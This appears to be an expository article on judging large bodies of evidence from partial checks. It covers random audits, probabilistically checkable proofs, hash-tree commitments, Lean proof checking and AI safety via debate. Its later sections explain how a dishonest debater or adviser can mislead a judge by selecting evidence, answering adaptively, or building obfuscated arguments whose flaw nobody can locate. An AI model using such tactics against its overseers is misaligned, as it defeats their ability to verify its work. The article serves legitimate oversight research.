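# Judging from small, selectively revealed pieces of evidence

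## Judging from a few pieces of the evidence

Partial checking means judging a large body of evidence after examining only a little of it. A tax inspector with a week cannot read a company's million invoices, so she reads some of them. A programmer who approves a change to a large piece of software usually reads only the lines that changed. How much to trust such a judgment depends partly on how many pieces were examined, and often more on how they were chosen. Someone who shows only genuine documents can still create a false impression by choosing which ones to show.

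Statisticians, auditors, economists and computer scientists have worked on versions of this problem, mostly under different names. More recently, researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems have worked on it too.

### The terms

The *judge* is the person or program that must reach a verdict after checking only part of the evidence. Computer scientists tend to call the judge a "verifier", and economists a "receiver" or "listener". A *query* is a single check, in which the judge learns the true value of one piece of evidence. Evidence therefore can't be forged, and the judge can be deceived only through the choice of which pieces she sees.

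Whoever or whatever makes that choice is the *selector*, and there are four possibilities. The selector can be chance, as when Texas officials began in November 2026 to check reported election results, including the US Senate race, against paper ballots picked at random by a procedure that the public can watch (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). It can be the judge herself, like a shopper who tips up a punnet of strawberries to look at the ones underneath. It can be an interested party, like a job applicant who picks three referees from everyone she has ever worked with. Or two opponents can share the choice, as when neighbours who go to court over a fence each bring the photographs and letters that help their own side.

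A *spot check* is an inspection of a few pieces chosen by the judge or at random. The applicant's three references are not a spot check, however carefully the employer reads them, because the applicant chose them.

AI researchers often study two procedures for advising a judge. In a *debate*, two opponents argue before the judge, and each may reveal evidence. In a *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer and chooses which evidence to reveal. Experimenters use consultancies mainly as a comparison, to find out what an opponent adds.

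*Commitment* means fixing the evidence or the claim before anyone knows which pieces the judge will check, so that nobody can tailor it to the check. A student commits to the contents of an exercise book by handing in the whole book before the teacher decides which page to mark.

*Completeness* is the probability that the judge accepts a true claim that someone honestly defends. *Soundness* is the guarantee that the judge will rarely accept a false claim, whatever its defender does. This is a demanding standard because it has to hold against the cleverest possible selection of evidence, not just the usual one. A judge who accepts everything has perfect completeness and no soundness, so evaluating a procedure requires both measures.

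The last two terms describe how the judge interprets the evidence. Suppose the job applicant's three references are all glowing. An employer who takes the *literal reading* treats them as if they came from three former colleagues picked at random. An employer who takes the *sceptical reading* asks why the applicant chose these three, notices that her last manager is missing, and counts that against her.

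### An example with 10,000 records

A firm keeps 10,000 records and claims that all of them are true. In fact 100 are false. The judge has time for 100 queries, and she draws each record at random from the full 10,000, putting it back afterwards. Any one draw misses the false records with probability 0.99. All 100 draws miss them with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that she finds at least one. In general, if a share *p* of the records is false and the judge makes *n* random queries,

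chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Putting records back simplifies the arithmetic. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues work out the case where the judge never draws the same piece twice. A customer has stored a file with an untrusted company and wants to know, without downloading the file, that the company still has it. Their bounds put the chance in the example between 63.4% and 63.8%, so the difference is negligible. They also show that if 1% of 10,000 blocks are corrupted, 460 random checks expose the damage more than 99% of the time. The size of the file hardly matters, since about 460 checks would still be enough for a million blocks with the same 1% corrupted.

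Widespread problems take even less effort to find. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors pick pieces of an AI company's research and question the responsible staff to find out whether anyone there understands the work. If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. When failure rates are low, the proposal therefore has auditors follow warning signs as well, so the auditors, who judge the evidence, also choose part of it.

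Suppose instead that only one of the 10,000 records is false. The same 100 queries find it about 1% of the time, and the judge would have to read 9,900 different records to find it 99% of the time. This matters when one bad piece is enough to do harm. Ateniese and colleagues note that changing a single bit can destroy an encrypted file, and they conclude that random checking alone gives no satisfactory protection against such small damage. They change the evidence instead of adding checks. Before handing over the file, its owner adds redundant blocks from which lost ones can be rebuilt, and conceals which blocks belong together. The owner can then repair a little damage, and anyone who wants to ruin the file for good has to corrupt many blocks, which random checks are likely to catch.

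Finally, suppose the record keeper picks the 100 records. If 100 of the 10,000 records are false, the judge's chance of finding one falls to zero. The keeper has 9,900 true records to choose from, enough for 99 such inspections without showing any record twice. A judge who takes the literal reading will be impressed, since a random sample of 100 would have less than a 1% chance of containing no false records if even 5% of the records were false. But the keeper could have shown her the same 100 records even if all the others were false.

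Adding an opponent reverses the result. Suppose a rival has read all 10,000 records and wants the keeper caught. He points to a false record, and the judge needs only one query to catch the keeper, even if no other record is false. This works only if the rival knows where the false record is and wants to reveal it. If he doesn't know, his choice is no better than a random draw.

### Three questions about any partial check

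The example suggests asking who chooses the pieces in any check of this kind. With 100 queries, the chance of detection was 63% when the queries were chosen at random and zero when the keeper chose them.

It also matters whether the evidence was fixed before the pieces to be revealed were chosen. Suppose the 100 records are picked at random, but the keeper learns their numbers the evening before she has to hand them over. On average only one of them will be false. If she corrects any false ones overnight, the judge's chance of detection is again zero, even though the draw was random. In the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, staff might cram, so the auditors prepare without telling them and then call the meeting at short notice.

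The effect of a check also depends on what the judge does when it fails. If she only has each false record corrected as she finds it, 100 queries remove about one and leave 99. If a single false record leads her to examine the whole archive, the keeper has a 63% chance of losing all 100. If a keeper who is caught forfeits the gain from the fraud and pays a fine, then with 100 false records a fine of about 60% of the gain is enough to make the fraud a losing bet. With one false record, the fine has to be about 100 times the gain.

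Colorado's election audits follow written rules that answer each question. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), a county whose voting system can export a record of each ballot must upload that file and its hash to the state by the tenth day after the election. The hash is a short string computed from the file, and it will no longer match if anyone alters a vote. On the thirteenth day, after the upload deadline, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die to produce a 20-digit number, which a program uses to select the ballots to inspect. The 2025 meeting used twenty separate dice, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*. Audit boards nominated by the two major parties' county chairs then compare the selected paper ballots with the uploaded record. If the comparison leaves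 too much doubt, the state draws more ballots, and the audit can expand to a full hand count.

For these comparisons, a wrong statewide result must have no more than a 5% chance of surviving the audit, which is in effect a soundness guarantee. State officials choose which contests to audit rather than leaving it to chance, based on factors such as how close the result was and whether there is cause for concern about the count.

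### Why overseers of AI face the problem

People who supervise AI systems may be able to check only part of the output, because it is too long to read in full or too hard to assess even after they read it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue against each other before a human judge. It addresses the possibility that the material under debate is too large for a person to view in full. The question might concern a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or the entire internet, and the answer might be a 100-page report on monetary policy. The agents work with all of the material and reveal small parts of it to the judge, such as one region of the picture or a piece of a web page. When answers are long, each agent commits to its complete answer at the start, and either agent may reveal parts of either answer during the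 debate.

The proposal requires that the revealed part cannot be a lie, a condition that is also built into the definition of a query. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. They tried a small version in which the pieces were single pixels of a handwritten digit. Whether the idea works on a larger scale depends on whether lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question.

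Seven years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied the idea to a hypothetical AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could direct a human to a few lines, and the human could quickly judge whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. As in the example of the rival with the false record, a few lines can prove that a contract is flawed but not that it is sound. If the second AI finds no flaws to point to, how much the judge can conclude depends on that AI's skill and motives.

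Judging can also be difficult when all the evidence is visible. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to assess a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The board is small and she can see all of it, but she doesn't know the reasons for the move, and reading more of the board won't reveal them.

For now, length may be the more pressing problem of the two. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content goes beyond what experts can understand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers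 still have to read those lines, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if they can't keep up.

Some researchers doubt that inspecting finished output is the right kind of check. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make errors that output review does not reliably catch, and testing them thoroughly in advance costs more than most users can afford. The paper argues for supervising agents while they work. Checking would still be partial, because every step the agent takes would be added to the evidence and the overseer would have to look at some steps and skip others.

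### What theory, experiment and field records can show

The calculation about 10,000 records holds for any records, provided that the draw is random and each query returns a true answer. Mathematical results about partial checking generally hold in every case that meets their assumptions, and they can determine completeness and soundness exactly, against every possible strategy of deception. But no proof can establish whether a particular auditor or language model meets those assumptions.

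Controlled experiments can test that, because the experimenter knows the right answer, decides who selects the evidence, and counts how often the judge is correct. But they are somewhat artificial. To imitate an adviser far more capable than the judge, experimenters usually let the adviser read a text and hide it from the judge. Shah and colleagues point out that this does not weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas a future AI might also reason better than its judge or be much more persuasive. Experimenters can instead use a weaker AI as the judge, but it may be too weak to follow the arguments.

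Field records, such as audit files and code reviews, come from people with real deadlines and something at stake. They are still scarce for AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a literature of mostly artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument, with little about how people oversee AI at work. Field records are also hard to interpret, because an error that nobody caught leaves no entry. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in open-source AI projects made less than half as many comments per thousand lines of code in June 2026 as in early 2024. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or there may be less in the code to object to. Bodkin's team treats the drop as a reason for auditors to look more closely, and adds that a steady rate would not have proved that anyone understood the code.

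## Proofs that can be checked at a few random places

Mathematical proofs are hard to spot-check because a single false line can invalidate a proof, however many sound pages surround it. Checking one is like looking for one false record among 10,000. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Several mathematicians checked it intensively, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, it took two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which Wiles then spent about a year repairing. Someone who had read only a few random pages would probably have missed the gap.

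The file owner in Ateniese and colleagues' scheme used redundant blocks to guard against small damage. Around 1990, computer scientists found a comparable method for proofs. The *prover*, who writes the proof, rewrites it in a longer, redundant format. An honest prover's text passes every possible check if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, a large share of the checks fail no matter what the prover writes, so the judge needs to make only a few at random. A text in this format is called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP.

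### Turning the claim into a formula

The first step, as Sudan explains in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009), is to replace the claim with a long logical formula made of short clauses. Each clause involves three true-or-false variables, such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₄ is false, or *x*₇ is true". For any mathematical claim and any length *N*, a mechanical procedure produces a formula whose clauses can all be true at once exactly when the claim has a formal proof of at most *N* symbols. The proof is now a list of values for the variables, and a machine can check it by testing whether it makes every clause true.

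Anyone who knows of a violated clause can show the judge the three values involved, and she can reject the proof immediately. But a violated clause can be hard to find. Many unsatisfiable formulas have assignments that violate only one clause, and a dishonest prover will look for one of those. If the formula has a million clauses, the judge needs about 690,000 random checks for an even chance of finding the violated one.

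### A local test with numbers

To do better, the prover encodes his list of values. One simple code works as follows. Take a message of three bits, and for every possible selection of its positions, write 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if they contain an even number. Here are the tables for two messages that differ only in the last bit (the selection 011 means the second and third positions):

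| Selection | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Message 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tables disagree in four places out of eight. For messages of any length, the tables of two different messages disagree in exactly half their entries, even if the messages differ in one bit out of a thousand.

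A dishonest prover might not write a valid table. The judge can test for this with a method that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1990. Valid tables are *linear*, which means that the entries for any two selections *x* and *y* add up to the entry for *x* + *y*. Addition here is bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The judge draws *x* and *y* at random, reads the three entries, and rejects the table if they don't add up. Suppose she draws 110 and 011, whose sum is 101. In the table for message 101, the three entries are 1, 1 and 0, and 1 + 1 = 0, so the table passes. A valid table passes on every draw, so the test has 100% completeness.

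Now suppose the prover flips the entry for 101 from 0 to 1. The same draw fails, as do 17 others out of the 64 possible draws, so the judge catches the flip 28% of the time although only one entry in eight is wrong.

Dana Moshkovitz's 2016 lecture notes on linearity testing, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, give a guarantee for tables of any size. If a table differs from every valid table in at least a share *δ* of its entries, one test rejects it with probability at least *δ*. The notes prove a slightly weaker bound, the smaller of 2/9 and *δ*/2, by constructing a corrected table. For each selection *x*, every *y* votes for the sum of the entries for *y* and *x* + *y*, and the value with the most votes becomes the corrected entry for *x*. If the test fails less than 2/9 of the time, every winning value has more than two thirds of the vote, which is enough to prove that the corrected table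 is valid. The share of entries where the corrected table differs from the prover's is also at most twice the share of tests that fail.

A table that is at least 10% wrong fails each test at least 10% of the time. If the judge runs 44 independent tests, reading 132 entries in total, she will miss the problem less than 1% of the time, whether the table has a thousand entries or a billion. Each test must read at least three entries, because in some badly wrong tables, any two entries the judge picks will match some valid table.

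A few wrong entries in a huge table will still go undetected, but the judge can correct for them. To find the correct entry for some selection *x*₀, she draws a random *x*, reads the entries for *x* and *x*₀ + *x*, and adds them. With 1% of the entries wrong, she gets the right value at least 98% of the time, even if the prover corrupted the entry for *x*₀ itself.

### How one error spreads

So far the judge knows only that the table is close to a valid encoding of some message. She still has to find out whether that message satisfies the formula.

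Suppose the formula amounts to 1,000 equations, each of which requires a certain set of message bits to contain either an odd or an even number of 1s. If the prover's message violates one equation, a judge who checks a single equation at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the violation. Instead, she tosses a coin for each equation and adds together all those that come up heads. Half the time the violated equation is among them, and the total is wrong. If the message violates several equations, the total is wrong whenever she includes an odd number of them, which also happens exactly half the time.

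The total is also an equation about the parity of a selection of bits, and the table already has an entry for that selection, so the judge can check the sum of about 500 equations by reading two entries. Her chance of catching the prover rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in two.

Real formulas also involve products of bits. The prover supplies a second table for the products of all pairs, and the judge uses a few more queries to check that the two tables are consistent with each other. The number of queries stays the same however long the message is.

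The drawback is the size of the tables. A 300-bit message would need 2^300 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of the work in the full theory is getting the same effect with a text of reasonable length.

### The PCP theorem

According to the *PCP theorem*, this is always possible. For a formula of length *n*, a prover can write a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of *n*, and the judge can check it using O(log *n*) random bits and a constant number of queries. She always accepts a correct proof, and she accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, whatever the prover has written. She needs very few coin tosses because 20 are enough to pick one of about a million possible checks, and doubling the formula's length adds only a fixed number of tosses.

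Repeating the check quickly reduces an error rate of 1/2. If each check misses a false claim half the time, ten independent checks all miss it with probability (1/2)^10, about once in 1,000, and 20 checks about once in a million. One failed check is enough to reject a proof, because a correct proof never fails.

Irit Dinur's 2005 proof of the theorem spreads the error in stages. As Sudan describes it, she starts from a puzzle like colouring a map with three colours, in which a cheat may need to break only one rule in a million. She then rewrites the puzzle repeatedly. Each rewrite lengthens it by a constant factor and doubles the share of rules that any attempted solution must break, until that share reaches a fixed level. Starting from one in a million, this takes at most 20 rounds.

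O'Donnell, in *A history of the PCP Theorem*, traces the theorem to 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, published the idea of an interactive proof, in which a judge puts randomised questions to a prover. Few people expected this to add much power, but between 27 November 1989 and 17 January 1990 researchers circulated four emails proving that it could verify far more than anyone had thought. The last, from Babai, Fortnow and Lund, showed that a judge who questions several provers separately can quickly verify claims whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long. Others then applied the methods to proofs of ordinary length. Arora and Safra cut the number of queries to less than the logarithm of *n* in early 1992, and Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy reduced it to a constant within months. Nobody worked out the constant explicitly, but it was rumoured to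 be about a million.

Johan Håstad later showed that a checker can catch a false claim almost half the time by reading only three bits of the proof. Researchers mostly use the PCP theorem to study the limits of optimisation rather than to check proofs. It lets them show that for many problems, under standard assumptions, even finding a nearly optimal solution is intractable.

### Why the prover must write first

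All of these guarantees depend on the prover committing to a finished text before the judge asks for any entries. A prover who can make up answers on request doesn't need a table. If the judge asks for the entries at 110, 011 and 101, he can invent the first two and choose the third to fit. He passes the linearity test every time, even though the judge chose the entries at random and did the arithmetic correctly.

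The clause check fails in the same way. Suppose one clause requires *x* to be true and another requires it to be false. The prover answers "true" when the judge checks the first and "false" when she checks the second, and each answer looks fine because she checks one clause at a time. Theorists therefore define the prover in a PCP as an *oracle*. In Sudan's account, this means that he prepares a table of answers to every possible question and never departs from it.

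A judge can hold a real prover to a fixed text by making him hand over all of it, but the judge then has to receive and store something much longer than the original proof. The judge can instead question two provers who can't communicate. Neither knows what the judge has asked the other, so they can only be sure of agreeing if they settled their answers in advance.

In 1992 the cryptographer Joe Kilian showed how a single prover can commit himself to a text with a very short message, using a *hash tree*. The prover cuts the text into pieces and computes a hash of each one. He then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, is left. He sends the root to the judge, who chooses her queries only after receiving it.

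Suppose she asks for piece 6. The prover sends it with three hashes, one for piece 5, one for the pair 7 and 8, and one for the first four pieces together. She uses these to recompute the root and rejects if it doesn't match the one she received earlier. A text of about a million pieces needs 20 hashes per query, or 640 bytes at the usual size of 32 bytes each. The tree lets the judge check one piece without the rest of the text. In Colorado's election audits, by contrast, a county's hash covers a whole file, so anyone who wants to check it needs the whole file.

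To change a piece after seeing the query, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a well-designed hash function. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than the PCP theorem's, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

If a rejected prover can commit to a new text and try again, a cheat who gets through once in 1,000 attempts will need about 1,000 attempts on average. The judge can penalize failure, as with the fines for the dishonest record keeper, or run more checks. If each check independently misses a cheat half the time, the chance that forty checks all miss is about one in a trillion.

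### How far this carries over to oversight

We can't check an AI system's 100-page report by reading three random bits of it, useful as that would be, because reports, company accounts and most computer programs are not written in a code of this kind. Encoding them would not be enough either. Suppose the keeper of the 10,000 records, one of them false, writes them all out as a parity table. Her table is valid and passes every linearity test, even though it encodes a false record. The redundancy lets the judge detect damage to the text, but to detect a false record she also needs the equations, which means an exact rule that a machine could have used to mark every record right or wrong in the first place.

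Some properties of an invoice have such rules. For instance, the lines must add up to the total. But no one can compute from the text whether the goods arrived.

Human judgement is harder still. A lawyer may be able to spot the fatal lines in Shah and colleagues' AI-drafted contract, but nobody can write down the formula she is applying, so there is nothing to encode. Some theoretical work on debate therefore treats the human's judgement as an oracle that the procedure may consult. In practice, three bits of an encoded essay would also mean nothing to a reader, so a person who checked an essay this way would learn that it had passed but nothing about its content.

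Ordinary records have some redundancy, but of a weaker kind. A company that invents a sale has to enter it both as revenue and as cash or money owed by a customer, and the customer's own books may not agree. This gives a random check more chances to find the lie. But the false sale might affect only four entries out of a million, whereas a PCP would put errors in a constant share of the entries.

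The method best suits claims about computations. Sudan suggested in 2009 that people might one day want a short check that a certain program, run on certain data, gave a certain result. The main barrier then was length. Early constructions made proofs enormously longer, but the best ones had already reduced the increase to a factor of some power of log *n*. Descendants of these proofs now let computers on some cryptocurrency networks verify large batches of transactions without redoing them. In principle, an AI company could use the same method to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but this would not show whether the answer was good.

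### Proof checkers that read every line

Mathematicians can now also avoid reading a long proof by having a computer check all of it. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author spells out every step, however trivial, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one, so sampling introduces no chance of error. The proof also needs no special encoding, although someone has to translate it into Lean, and until recently that took the most work.

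In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Their proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled it himself and confirmed that it checks out, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026). On a machine with 96 cores this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. (A PCP could in principle shorten even that. "Lean accepts this file" is a claim about a computation, so a prover could encode it and let a judge with a laptop check a few places.)

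People still have to read the theorem's statement, because the kernel can't check whether it is the one the authors meant to prove. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose one-line statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, that line was the only Lean that people wrote during the run, and a program called a comparator confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib. The proof uses very advanced mathematics, but if an agent had defined one of the advanced concepts wrongly, the final theorem would still be true, since the concept doesn't appear in it. The agents still had reason to be careful with intermediate statements, because a false one can't be proved. They usually checked each other's statements before starting work, and caught several false ones early.

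A reader should also check what the proof assumes. Lean lets authors leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or add an axiom of their own. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) uses an axiom that allows any proof to be skipped, which was reasonable because the aim was only to state a theorem. In a finished proof, the same axiom would make the kernel's check worthless. The Fermat proof has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker itself can also have bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one, since patched, that let a bogus few-line proof through. Anthropic had also run its own proof through two independent external checkers.

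Van Doorn's theorem was the classification of finite simple groups, which is much harder to state than Fermat's. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is a complete list of them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 further infinite families, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines in October, which AI agents directed by the company's staff had written in 24 days.

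To know what this proof establishes, a person has to understand the definition of every family and sporadic group on the list. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements. Constructing the groups and proving basic facts about them is a big project in itself. By September, Höhn had completed eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups (*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, 2026).

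Some mistakes in a definition would be more dangerous than others. If the list left out a real group, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. But if a definition on the list were too broad, the mistake could go unnoticed. In an extreme case, if "sporadic" were defined as "simple and not in any of the families", the theorem would be true and almost trivial to prove, and the kernel would accept it. A reader with limited time can therefore focus on whether any entry on the list lets in too much and whether the definition of "finite simple group" lets in too little.

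Checking every line also turned up errors in the literature that human readers had missed for decades. Most were typos, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, had to take a different route from the published argument.

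The check changed little for Fermat's theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the proof, and he thinks the greater benefit will come in areas where papers rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written out. He is also continuing his own project. He promised his funders, among other things, a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

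## Debates in which two opponents choose what the judge checks

Most claims that people need to check can't be written in Lean or encoded as a PCP, so random checks will usually miss a single false entry. An opponent who knows where the false entry is can point the judge to it, like the rival who had read all 10,000 records, and a debate gives him a reason to do so.

### Halving a disputed total

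Suppose a treasurer claims that 1,024 payments come to £500,900. The true total is £500,000, but he entered one payment of £100 as £1,000. The judge has time to look up only one payment in the bank's records. If she picks one at random, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

Now suppose an opponent who has read all the records takes part. The treasurer has to split his total into one figure for the first 512 payments and another for the last 512, and the judge checks that the two add up to £500,900. Because the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false. The opponent names a false half, and the treasurer splits it in the same way. The number of payments in dispute falls to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. The treasurer has given a figure for that payment, and the judge checks it against the record.

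The treasurer can move the error but can't get rid of it. If he gives the true figure for the half that contains the £1,000 entry, the extra £900 must go into the other half, and he will end up defending a false figure for some other payment. If his total had been true, he could have given the true figure every time, and the final payment would have checked out whichever halves the opponent chose. So the judge reaches the right verdict in both cases with one query and ten additions. A billion payments would take 30 rounds, but the judge would still need only one query.

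The debate settles only the claim about the total. If two false entries cancelled out, the total would still be correct, and the treasurer could win by defending it honestly.

### Computations too long to write out

With only 1,024 payments, the treasurer could hand over the list and the opponent could point to the false entry. Halving becomes more useful when the list is too long for anyone to write out, as in a computation with 2^100 steps. The claimant describes the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point, and the opponent picks the half in which he thinks something went wrong. After 100 rounds, one step remains, and the judge checks whether the state after it follows from the state before it.

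This argument proves the main theorem in Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, that a judge with a moderate amount of time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Moderate" means at most a fixed power of the problem's length. The limit on memory matters because the claimant has to write out the memory's contents in every round. On her own, the judge could solve only the problems in P, which take a moderate amount of time. With one adviser who gives her a written proof, she could solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

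Irving and colleagues give the example of Go with a limit on the number of moves. To settle whether the first player can force a win, two perfect debaters can play a game, and the judge only has to see who won.

Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor had already combined debate with the PCP theorem in 1993. In their *probabilistically checkable debate systems*, two players take turns writing a debate, and the judge then tosses O(log *n*) coins to choose a constant number of bits to read. This is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE. The judge chooses the bits at random, but the opponent's contributions ensure that a false claim fails a fixed share of the possible checks. Like the PCP theorem, the result was mainly useful for studying the limits of optimisation.

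### How much of a debate the judge has to read

The judge in the treasurer's case makes one query, but she also has to read the opponent's ten choices to find the right payment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count this reading too in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Their *debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. The debate can be any length, since only the bits she reads count.

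One of their methods represents a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify the gate and three more for its output and two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge therefore reads 23 bits.

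For a shallow circuit, the judge can read fewer bits if the debaters trace a path through it. Suppose they disagree about whether the circuit outputs 0 or 1, and its last gate is an AND, which outputs 0 if either input is 0. The debater arguing for 0 has to point to an input that is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, his opponent has to point to an input of the OR gate that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads one bit per move and then the bit they have reached, so the total is at most the circuit's depth plus one.

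The judge must also read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer can depend on any of the *n* bits in the question, or 20 for a question of a million bits. Each bit she reads can send her to one of two places next, so reading *ℓ* bits lets her reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* places across all the ways the debate could go, and she must be able to reach every bit of the question. Letting her toss coins lowers this minimum by at most three bits. Condon's team could use a constant number only because they didn't count the bits of the question, which their judge could read in full.

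The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a hint of moderate length for each length of question. So if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum, and by their formula a problem computed by a circuit with a trillion gates could take 43.

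Proving that some problem in NP requires the judge to check even slightly more bits than the minimum would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If such a problem required log₂ *n* + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8*n* gates, because a smaller circuit would let the judge check fewer bits. The best lower bound that the paper cites for any problem in NP is about 5*n* gates.

### When some of the steps are human judgements

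These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always work out which gate is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power, and the judge does far less work than either.

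Some steps of the computation can also be questions for a person, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. The theory treats the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The PCP theorem fails for computations like this, but debate still works. One debater writes out all the steps, including his predictions of the person's answers. The opponent names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it, asking the person if necessary. The number of questions for the person stays constant however long the argument is.

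The judge can also cross-examine copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, just as she could question two separate provers. If the debater is a language model, she only has to run it again without the earlier messages.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a computation has *T* steps and the probability of each human answer is off by 1/*T*, each error would be too small to notice, but together they could change the result. The 2023 paper therefore requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that shifting the probabilities of the human answers by up to *δ* shifts the probability of the final answer by less than *Kδ*. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² instead of with the length of the argument. The method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, and for some procedures *K* is about as large as *T*.

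The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study, claiming a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. The opponent challenges this step, so the judge asks a sample of people. If close enough to 75% of them see the flaw, the first debater wins.

Even for *K* = 1, the published protocol tolerates a difference of only 1/600 and prescribes a sample of roughly 20 million answers. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, so the judge has to repeat the whole protocol to be confident. The version of the proof checked in Lean has different constants, but the number of human judgements, though constant, can still be too large to be practical.

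### Flaws that neither side can find

All of these methods rely on the opponent knowing, or being able to work out, where the flaw is. In 2020 Beth Barnes drew attention to *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments where neither debater can tell which step is wrong, even though both may know that the argument is false.

In the standard example, a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The opponent can quickly find out that the number isn't prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known way to find them in a reasonable time. The first debater splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent doesn't know which, and he faces the same problem in every later round.

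The treasurer's opponent would be in the same position if he knew that the total was wrong but not which payment was false. He would have to guess in each of the ten rounds, so his chance of reaching the false payment would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if the judge had picked a payment at random. The judge can't just take his word that there is a flaw somewhere, because an opponent attacking a true claim could say the same thing.

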